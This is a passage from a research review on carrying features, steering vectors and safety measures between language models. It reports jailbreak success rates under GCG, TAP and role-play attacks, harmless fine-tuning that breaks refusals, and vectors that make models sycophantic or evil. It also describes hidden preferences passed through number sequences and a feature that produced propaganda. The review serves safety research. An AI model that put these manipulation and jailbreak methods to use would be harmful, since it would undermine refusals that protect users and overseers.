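$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length prevents the model with the largest activations from determining the choice of features alone. Suppose one model gives two features the strengths 900 and 300, and another gives them 1 and 9. Adding the raw numbers favours the first feature by 901 to 309. After the division, the totals are 1.06 and 1.31, which favours the second. The division affects only the choice of features, and each model's reconstruction still uses its own undivided strengths.

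In half of the training steps, the SAE selects features using only one randomly chosen model, so researchers can use the finished SAE on a single model. The SAE is also trained to reconstruct the other three models' activations from each model's feature strengths.

The table compares this SAE with a separate SAE for each model and with two other shared methods. The results are averages over the four models. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

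| Method | Variance explained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE, one model alone | 0.803 | 0.330 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.515 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.869 |

The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. But it damages predictions about 20% more than the separate SAEs do on average, and 66% more for Qwen3. The crosscoder's average explained variance is low mainly because it explained only 23% in Gemma, compared with 68–69% in the other three models.

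How often features match across two models depends partly on how the SAEs are trained. With SharedSAE, a feature's strengths in different models correlated 1.8 times as highly as those of features matched after training separate SAEs. But SharedSAE is trained so that the same features are active in each model and so that one model's activations can be reconstructed from another's feature strengths. The result is evidence that a shared set of features can describe the models, but it doesn't show that separate training would have found those features.

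Feature descriptions are a fairer test because training didn't use them. Ognev and colleagues automatically generated a description of each feature and scored how clearly it identified the feature. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four, compared with 0.98 when they had to be clear in the model being tested. Only 17% of features had a description that was clear in at least one model. Separate SAEs had clear descriptions for only 4–10% of their features, however, so the low rate seems to be a limitation of automatic labelling and not of sharing.

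The shared features were less alike in their effects than in the texts that activate them. Across models, scores for how well a description fits the texts that activate a feature correlated at about 0.92, but scores for whether the feature changes the output as the description predicts correlated at only 0.37. In several examples, steering with the same feature pushed all four models toward the same concept, but features that detect single tokens never worked for steering. Directions likewise transferred better for detection than for control.

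### Adding a new model to an existing dictionary

Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for a new model. They selected the active features from the original models' activations in half of the training steps and from the new model's activations alone in the other half. They report the variance explained as a share of the variance that the new model's own SAE explains.

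| New model | Share of its own SAE's performance |
|---|---|
| Each of the four original models, left out in turn | 98% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most layers | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101% |

These figures were computed from the new model's activations alone. An encoder and a decoder have many adjustable parameters, so good reconstruction could mean that they simply relearned the features from those activations. A test in which the original models' activations determine which features are active gives better evidence of shared features. In that test, the new model still reached about 94–96% of its own SAE's performance. So knowing which features are active in other models is nearly enough to describe this one, as long as the features' strengths and directions are fitted to the new model.

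*Atlas-Alignment* takes less work for each new model, fitting only a linear map into the labelled Concept Atlas, so one good atlas can serve many models. When Ognev and colleagues applied such a linear alignment to their own dictionary, it explained only 67–69% as much variance as a separate SAE. The feature strengths still correlated with those in the original models at 0.72–0.76, compared with 0.78 for their own method. A linear map may therefore be good enough to find a labelled concept, even though it misses much of the activation.

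*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to map each model's activations into a common space and trains one SAE there. The SAE left 13–15% of the variance unexplained for its four training models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), and 11% for OLMo, which it had not seen. These figures are lower than SharedSAE's, but they leave out the information lost when the adapters map activations into the common space. For 590 features, the researchers compared the texts that activate each feature most strongly in different models. At the median, 57% of the texts on at least one model's list were on both.

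The evidence for shared dictionaries so far comes mostly from small models. SharedSAE used base models of about 1 billion parameters, English educational web pages, and one layer about 85% of the way through each model. In the middle layers, results from the same recipe varied between models, and Ognev and colleagues didn't search for the best depth.

### Rebuilding a steering vector from shared features

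A shared dictionary can also translate a steering vector from one model to another. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using text from web pages and chats. They aligned the different tokenizers in much the same way as SharedSAE. Each shared feature has a direction in Llama and a corresponding direction in Qwen.

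They took a vector $v^A$ that makes Llama sycophantic and found the $n$ shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity to it. The Qwen vector is the average of the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by those similarities:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A)$$

Suppose a Llama activation has two numbers, a Qwen activation has three, and the models share two features. The features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in Llama, and (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) in Qwen. The Llama vector (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two Llama directions. The translated vector is the average of the Qwen directions weighted by those similarities, which is (0.6, 0, 0.8)/1.4, or about (0.43, 0, 0.57).

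A single feature would not have been enough to reconstruct the sycophancy vector. The closest of the 131,072 Llama directions had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the vector, accounting for about 14% of its squared length. For the vectors that make Llama evil or prone to hallucination, the highest similarities were 0.35 and 0.26.

When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen with the translated vector, its replies became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama's. Their evidence is mainly sample replies, without scores comparing the vector to Qwen's own sycophancy vector or to a random combination of features, so it is unclear how close its effect comes to that of Qwen's own vector. Still, the result is less open to the objection that the map learned sycophancy from the fitting data, because they trained the crosscoder on general text, not on examples of sycophancy.

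An affine map acts on the whole vector, while the crosscoder keeps only the part that the chosen shared features can express. This may remove some noise, but it also removes any part of the behaviour that depends on features the target model lacks.

### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder mainly to find such differences. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error more. In experiments on artificial data with known features, features exclusive to one model always appeared later in training than shared ones. They therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that can rebuild only one model's activations. On the artificial data, this found more of the true exclusive features but also produced more false ones.

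The researchers set the number of exclusive features in such a crosscoder in advance, so it does not measure how different the models are. To check individual features, they fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, and a feature counted as highly exclusive if its effects in the two models were very different.

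One such feature in Qwen controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda about them, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. A feature in Llama controls claims of American superiority. Steering with either feature's direction had almost no effect in the other model. In a separate comparison with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted material.

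Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. The seed also affected which features they found. Three crosscoders trained with different seeds all had the broad Communist Party feature, but only two had the American feature.

A feature can be exclusive to one model even when both models can discuss the concept. Llama can discuss the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, but it seems to lack a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and has the same effect on its answers.

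## Why does transfer work at all, and what weakens it?

Transfer probably works because language models trained on similar text learn many of the same features, and a linear map can convert one model's representation of those features into another's. No experiment has confirmed every step of this explanation. Several things could weaken a transferred direction, but researchers have rarely tested them separately.

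### From shared features to a linear map

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* gives the most explicit version of the explanation. The hypothesis is that when two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map turns the activation at some layer of the source model into approximately the activation at some layer of the target, for any input that resembles the training data.

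The argument starts from a universal list of $n$ features. Each feature $i$ is a vector $w_i$ with $D$ numbers, and it has a strength $c_i(x)$ on input $x$, which is zero for most features. Adding up the active features gives a universal activation:

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(x)\, w_i$$

No model is wide enough to hold all of $u$. Each one holds a projection, meaning that it multiplies $u$ by its own matrix, $B_S$ for the source and $B_T$ for the target, and adds its own constant:

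$$h_S = B_S\, u + b_S, \qquad h_T = B_T\, u + b_T$$

The same $u$ appears in both equations. This is the strength premise, the assumption that both models activate the same features with the same strengths on any given input.

The map follows in two steps. Subtracting $b_S$ from the source's activation and multiplying by the pseudo-inverse $B_S^{+}$, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has, gives an estimate of $u$. Multiplying that estimate by $B_T$ and adding $b_T$ gives the target's activation:

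$$h_T \approx M h_S + c, \qquad M = B_T B_S^{+}, \qquad c = b_T - M b_S$$

The paper writes this as an equality, but it is exact only if the target keeps nothing that the source discards. Suppose $u$ has three numbers, a small model keeps the first two, and a large model keeps all three. The universal activations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 5) both become (1, 2) in the small model, so no map from the small model to the large one can recover the third number. The formula returns (1, 2, 0) for both. The map from the large model to the small one is exact.

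This fits the stitching results of Chen and colleagues. In all three model families, mapping from the smaller model into the larger one did more damage than mapping the other way.

A map fitted to data can do better than the formula by exploiting regularities in the text. For example, if the third number usually equals the sum of the first two, the map learns to fill in that sum, which is right for (1, 2, 3) but wrong for (1, 2, 5). A fitted map therefore depends on the text used to fit it as well as on the two models.

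### How well the premises hold up

The researchers tested whether the features of two models are linearly related. They used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and looked for the matrix that best turns the 9B model's list of feature directions into the 2B model's list. The total error, the square root of the summed squared errors, was about 114. Random matrices of the same shape gave much larger errors. The researchers call this strong evidence of a linear relationship.

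I don't think the result is evidence either way. The test pairs features by their position in each SAE's list, but separately trained SAEs have no reason to list their features in the same order. The fit also has 3,584 adjustable numbers for each column of 16,384 entries, so it would remove about 22% of the squared total even if the two lists were unrelated. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the squared total is 16,384, and an unrelated pair would leave an error of about $\sqrt{0.78 \times 16{,}384} \approx 113$. The random matrices may have done worse because their entries were larger.

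Better evidence for shared features comes from Lan and colleagues, who matched features from different models by when they activate, then compared their directions. But the match holds only for the minority of features that passed their filters, and even two SAEs trained on the same model learn many different features.

The strength premise is the most demanding of the three. If a model had no more features than dimensions, a map could correct for any fixed difference in strength by stretching the space. With superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, and a map can't correct for every such difference. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and both models represent three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but the target uses the third at double strength. A text with only the third feature gives (1, 1) in the source and (2, 2) in the target. A text with the first two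 features gives (1, 1) in both models. No function of the source's activation can give the target's activation for both texts.

Such exact collisions should be rare when activations have thousands of dimensions and few features are active at once, so a linear map can still be roughly right. Measured feature strengths also agree only roughly across models. When Ognev and colleagues added new models to their shared dictionary, the strengths in the new models correlated at 0.78 with those in the original ones, even though training encouraged them to agree.

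The conditions on tokenizers and training data seem stricter than necessary. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have different tokenizers, yet Sadeghi and Becker transferred steering vectors between them and kept 44–93% of the native effect. It is more useful to ask how large a map's error is than whether a map exists, but the hypothesis does not define "approximately".

Yao and colleagues warn that if the allowed linear maps are flexible enough, almost any two models can appear to converge on a finite sample. A good fit to a few texts is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis.

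It is also unclear how large a difference in model size the hypothesis covers. The researchers ask whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, which is 700 times larger. Vitenko's transfer, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, covers a 138-fold difference for a single behaviour.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A broader explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes it as the claim that neural networks become more alike as they scale, even when they have different architectures or handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. The suggested reason is that they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Unlike the transferability hypothesis, it predicts that similarity increases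 with capability, and it doesn't require a linear map or shared training data.

The evidence came from similarity scores between language models and vision models. One common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), computes how similar each pair of inputs is in each model's representations, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1.

Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why similarity scores between models rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. First, when activations have many dimensions and the test uses few inputs, chance alone produces some agreement, and more of it in wider models. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 32-layer models this way gives 1,024 chances to find a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

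To correct for this, they shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other, recompute the score (including the search for the best layers) many times, and take the 95th percentile $\tau$ of the results. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the Procrustes map, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Scores that measure only whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours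 but not on the distances between them.

The transfer methods described so far need two models to agree on more than which texts are nearest neighbours. For example, four texts could lie at 1, 2, 4 and 8 along a line in one model and at 1, 2, 3.1 and 4.3 in another. Each text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but no affine map takes the first positions to the second. So if a steering vector still works after a linear map, that is evidence that the models share more than nearest neighbours.

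The criticism applies only partly to transfer between language models. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with image and video models, and two language models may well be more alike than models of different types. They also question whether similarity grows with scale, but transfer only requires the two models involved to be similar enough.

The trend is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a global trend, so a trend that disappears after calibration may still have been real. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the global and local scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming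 but finds no consensus on what models converge to.

Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised models but only 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from the shared architecture, and after training the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input. An untrained model has no refusal behaviour to steer, so a high CKA alone can't predict whether a refusal direction will transfer.

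If the Platonic hypothesis is right, transfer should improve as both models become more capable. Sadeghi and Becker used three models of similar size, and Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each target, so neither experiment tests this.

### Effects that a steering vector has only in its own model

A steering vector also changes a model in ways unrelated to the concept, and these changes seem to differ between models. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered when they instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

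In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to explain how a student model can learn a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher wrote. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, which they estimated as a mean difference. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students no longer learned the preference. When they added the vector without giving the instruction, students did learn it.

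Their explanation is that the vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it prefers. The researchers filter out anything related to cats, but the number preferences remain in the training data. The student imitates those most easily by learning the vector itself, so it also starts to favour cats. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the cat vector lowered the loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the reduction the actual instruction produced.

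Preferences passed on through a teacher's numbers don't carry over to other models. The table shows how often a student named the cat as its favourite animal after training on those numbers.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
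| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Blank and colleagues also measured the effect directly for four animals and six emotions. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each with its own vector for the trait, and checked whether this made text from either model easier to predict. Each model's vectors reliably lowered the loss on that model's own text. OLMo's vectors raised the loss on numbers generated by Qwen and did not change it on Qwen's ordinary replies that showed the trait.

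OLMo's Instruct and Think versions share a base model. Steering the Instruct version with its own vectors lowered the loss by 61% on its own ordinary replies and by 57% on replies from the Think version. On number sequences, the benefit across versions was smaller but still positive.

These experiments show that two models' own vectors for the same trait affect unrelated text differently. None of them mapped a vector from one model to another, so they don't measure how much of its effect a vector loses in transfer. Subliminal learning fails between models of different sizes in the same family, but other researchers have successfully transferred steering vectors between such models. A vector's intended effect can therefore survive transfer even if its effect on number sequences doesn't.

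It is harder to explain why steering OLMo didn't help predict Qwen's ordinary replies. If both models represent love in the same way, steering OLMo toward love should make it better at predicting Qwen's loving replies. The two models may express the emotion in different words, or the steering strength may have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

### Which causes of loss have researchers isolated?

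A narrower source model mathematically limits the transfer, because mapped activations can't fill the wider model's space. This matters for a whole SAE, which needs many directions, but less for a steering vector, which needs only one. Chen and colleagues' language vectors did no better when they came from the wider model. On average, the transferred vectors had about half the native success rate from 9B to 2B and about two-thirds from 2B to 9B. The experiments don't separate the effect of source width from that of map quality, so a narrow source is only a possible cause of the weak steering.

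Researchers have partly isolated the effect of unmatched layers. Sudakov and colleagues tested a learned mix of layers, which predicted activations better than matching layers by relative depth. Its results for refusal steering were inconsistent, so its benefit for steering is unproven.

The best layer also depends on the concept. In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vector weakened from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.33 at layer 14, while their sentiment vector strengthened from 0.30 to 0.85. However, the permitted side effects differed between layers. They tested transfer at only one layer per model, and that layer can't be ideal for both concepts.

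Fitting the maps on unrepresentative text plausibly weakens transfer, but nobody has isolated this effect. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that their maps' poor fit on texts about the concepts may account for part of the steering loss. They don't report refitting the maps on such texts, which would show how much of the loss comes from the poor fit.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* comes closer to a test for refusal, because it fits one map partly on chats and another only on pre-training text. But the samples are small, and the paper lists the first map for chat models and the second for base models, so the comparison changes both the fitting data and the type of model.

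Rare concepts are a special case of the same problem. In ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$, if $E$ is the sum of a concept's squared activations over the fitting texts and nothing else varies along its direction, the fitted map recovers a fraction $E/(E+\lambda)$ of the correct map along that direction. This fraction is 90% for a common concept with $E = 9\lambda$ and 8% for one that is 100 times rarer. Chen and colleagues trained their maps by gradient steps without this penalty, but gradient training also tends to learn the directions with the most variation first.

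If a steering vector combines common and rare components, the map therefore tilts it toward the common ones, and rescaling the vector afterwards doesn't correct this. This would explain why the Czech vector failed, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of Czech in the fitting text to test it.

Researchers have shown that some concepts within a model are not single directions, but not that this weakens transfer between models. Blank and colleagues tried vectors for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering never produced the preference, and student models didn't learn it from the numbers either. In such cases the vector fails before any transfer. An accurate linear map can carry a plane or a cone as easily as a line, so a concept that needs several directions could transfer if researchers moved all of them.

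Steering could also be weaker in the target because its later layers respond differently, even to a perfectly mapped vector. This could happen even if the transferability hypothesis held exactly, since the hypothesis only concerns activations at one pair of layers. Current maps are too inaccurate to rule out the other causes, so researchers can't yet isolate this one.

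## Can a safety measure be built once and reused in other models?

Developers can often reuse a safety measure in other models, but this saves less work than one might expect. Computing a new direction in the target model takes only a few hundred prompts, and developers still have to choose a layer and strength for a reused direction and test it in that model. Reuse looks most useful when many models are fine-tuned from the same original.

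### Harm detectors

A detector is the easiest measure to reuse, because probes usually transfer better than steering vectors. Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether someone with only a few labelled prompts should transfer a direction from another model or compute a new one. They used the same $k$ labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba for both methods. To transfer a direction, they also ran these prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, fitted a ridge map on the $k$ pairs of activations, and used it to carry over a Llama direction computed from many labels. To compute a direction directly, they took the mean difference of Falcon-Mamba's activations on the $k$ prompts.

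They took the labelled prompts from seven of XSTest's eight harm categories and tested on the eighth. They did this with each category as the test set in turn, using 15 random draws of prompts each time.

| Labelled prompts | AUROC, transferred direction | AUROC, direction computed in Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

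At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the computed one caught 62.8%. At a threshold that flags 1%, the figures were 65.7% and 57.9%. The gain is small but fairly consistent, since the transferred direction was ahead in seven of the eight categories with 64 labels. The gain vanished when the test prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, because both methods then reached an AUROC of 1.00 with only four labels.

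The gain probably comes from how the prompts are weighted. The mean difference and a direction passed through a ridge map are both weighted sums of the target's activations on the fitting prompts, so the two methods differ only in the weights. The mean difference gives every harmful prompt the same weight, while the transfer method derives its weights from Llama's direction, which reflects many more kinds of harm.

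However, the experiment doesn't test the simplest alternative, which is to compute the direction in Falcon-Mamba from the same labelled prompts used for Llama. Anyone who has those prompts can do this, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model. Labels are scarce in the target model only if someone shares a direction without the prompts, perhaps because they are private, or if the labels depend on the model, as with questions that a particular model can't answer.

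Training a full detector in the target model isn't difficult either. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained classifiers directly on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. The classifiers have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists ease of retraining as one reason small probes are attractive for monitoring models that keep changing.

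A probe trained on one version of a model may work on another without retraining. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained harm probes on base models from four families and applied them to two successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The AUROC stayed similar, although the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set. An operator who reuses such a probe still has to recalibrate it and measure its false-alarm rate.

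Detectors can also fail in one model and not in another, so passing a test in one model is weak evidence that they will pass it in the next. Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template. In Llama, Mistral and Zamba2, the detectors flagged every one of these prompts because they had learned to respond to the template. In RWKV-6, the detector flagged none. Adding wrapped prompts to the training data solved the problem in Llama, Mistral and Zamba2's attention layers, but the detector in Zamba2's Mamba layers still flagged every wrapped harmless prompt.

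*HyperSafe* (2026) reuses a generator that builds a small classifier for each fine-tuned model, rather than reusing a direction. The generator uses measurements of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations, and the classifier sends harmful prompts to a refusal. In versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B that were not used to train the generator, harmful replies fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the models' tasks stayed within 1% on average. The generator must be trained first, but each new version then needs no safety data.

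Any detector, reused or not, also has to outperform the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors of internal harm signals do not outperform them at the same false-alarm rate.

### Strengthening refusal while the model runs

Bosco and Srinivasan's gate adds the refusal direction throughout the reply when a harm detector flags the prompt. They compared it with a much simpler defence that returns a fixed refusal message when the same detector flags a prompt.

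The table gives results for Falcon-Mamba with its own refusal direction. XSTest here means harmless prompts that sound harmful, and OR-Bench-hard is a more difficult set of such prompts.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gate | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

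The gate did no better because it repeats the detector's mistakes. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of those. The selectivity also comes entirely from the detector. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered on every prompt without it, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 12% with the gate.

Steering also has problems that a fixed refusal avoids:

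- Only one of the strengths they tried worked. Weaker steering didn't stop the attacks, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.
- They calibrated that strength on replies of 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, only 10.5% of the replies to one kind of jailbreak and 23.5% of the replies to another were coherent, and no strength they tried both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent.
- On Mistral, the gate made a role-play jailbreak more successful, raising its success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.
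- Steering can't make Codestral-Mamba refuse, but the detector still fired on every jailbroken harmful prompt there, so a fixed refusal would have worked.

Transferring the steering direction further weakens the case for the gate. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba, a direction mapped from Llama reduced attack success from 97.0% to 28.5%, and one mapped from Mistral reduced it to 29.5%. Falcon-Mamba's own direction had reduced it from 98.0% to 5.0% in their main experiment, but that experiment used different layers, so the transfer may not explain the whole gap.

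An operator needs only a detector to refuse harmful prompts, and the detector is also the part that transfers best. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this and present the gate as a test of whether the direction controls refusal, not as a better defence. Portable steering could still be useful for behaviours that no fixed message can replace, such as shorter reasoning or admitting uncertainty in the middle of an answer. It could also help when people download the weights and run the model themselves. Nobody can attach a detector in that case, so the change has to go into the weights.

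### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7% by fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the axes of the original's activation space, so a developer can copy the original's refusal direction into it without a map between the two models.

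Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write this direction into the weights. Their method, SPECTRA, edits the matrices $W$ through which one layer writes to the residual stream. They run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, record what $W$ writes, and find the dimensions that account for most of it. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those dimensions and $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, the new weights are

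$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

An output $h$ of the old weights therefore becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\, (r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$$

The edit amplifies the refusal signal already present in the layer's output, instead of adding the same vector to every output. Suppose each output has two numbers, $r$ is (1, 0), $\alpha$ is 0.5, and harmful prompts produce outputs along the line through (0.8, 0.6). A harmful output of (4, 3) lies on that line, so its first number grows by half and it becomes (6, 3). A harmless output of (−3, 4) is at right angles to the line, so its projection $\Pi h$ is zero and the edit leaves it unchanged.

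In real models, the separation is less clean. Chhabra and colleagues kept between half and three-quarters of the dimensions in the Llama models, so many harmless outputs must also pass partly through the projection.

The tests covered three fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and two of Gemma-2-9B-it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the target model comply, and TAP uses another language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies.

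| Model and field | Plain harmful requests | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

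The edit worked very well on Gemma and less well on the law and finance versions of Llama. Four of the five models rarely answered plain harmful requests before the edit, so most of the improvement is on jailbreaks and on requests from the model's own field. The comparison leaves out the original chat models, so it can't show whether the edit restored their level of safety or went beyond it.

The side effects look small. On 1,000 ordinary harmless instructions, the share of false refusals changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while five rival methods raised it by averages of 7.5 to 94 points. But Chhabra and colleagues don't report the rivals' attack success next to these figures, and a method that does nothing would add no false refusals. Ordinary instructions are also an easier test than harmless prompts that sound harmful.

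Most general ability scores changed by less than 3 points. The largest loss was 5 points, on yes-or-no reading questions for the Gemma finance model, which also had some of the largest safety gains. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each benchmark had about 200 questions. A test of that size could easily miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points.

In one experiment, copying the original model's direction worked better than computing a new one. On the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues wrote different directions into the same layer, without the projection. The GCG attack succeeded 31% of the time with no edit, 25% with the fine-tuned model's own direction and 4% with the original model's direction. They found the original direction much better at separating harmful from harmless outputs at the last token of the prompt.

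That may be due more to the token than to the model. Their selection procedure took the original direction from the last token and the fine-tuned model's direction from four tokens earlier. A direction from the fine-tuned model's last token would be a fairer comparison, but they didn't write that one into the weights.

### One patch for many descendants

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, test reuse on a larger scale. They extract a safety direction once from an original instruction-tuned model and package it as a small weight update that an operator can attach to or remove from any descendant of that model. They apply it to public fine-tuned models and score them on harmful requests, cyber misuse, refusals of harmless prompts, and general ability.

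The safety scores of eight descendants of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points below the instruction-tuned model's. The patch raised them by about 8.5 points, making the patched models safer on average than the instruction-tuned model. General ability had fallen by 9.5 points, and the patch barely changed that. Across all four scores, the patch recovered about 55% of the loss.

The average loss of safety is a little misleading because one of the eight "descendants" is the base model from before instruction training, which lost 17.5 points. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points.

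The patch suited the Qwen3-1.7B family less well. Its fine-tuned models had lost no safety on average, and their main problem was refusing too many harmless prompts. The patch still raised safety above the original model's level, but the trade-off between safety and refusals of harmless prompts was sharper and depended on how Han and Takahashi had extracted the direction. Strengthening refusal does not fix a model that already refuses too much, so an operator has to find out what is wrong with each descendant before applying the patch.

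The simplest alternative to a patch is a little more safety training. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning has damaged them. Even starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved attack success without changing the weights. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still represents harm, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. This would also explain why an old refusal direction can still work. Chhabra and colleagues compare SPECTRA with five methods, but not with a short round of safety training, so it isn't clear that the weight edit is better.

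The two teams also disagree about where the damage is. Guo and colleagues trace it to the last layers, while Chhabra and colleagues find that the refusal signal has already weakened before the middle layer they edit. They used different models and training data, so both could be right, in which case one patch may not suit every descendant.

### What reuse costs a defender

The table compares the three ways to get a direction for use in a target model.

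| | Carried over with a fitted map | Copied from the original model | Computed in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
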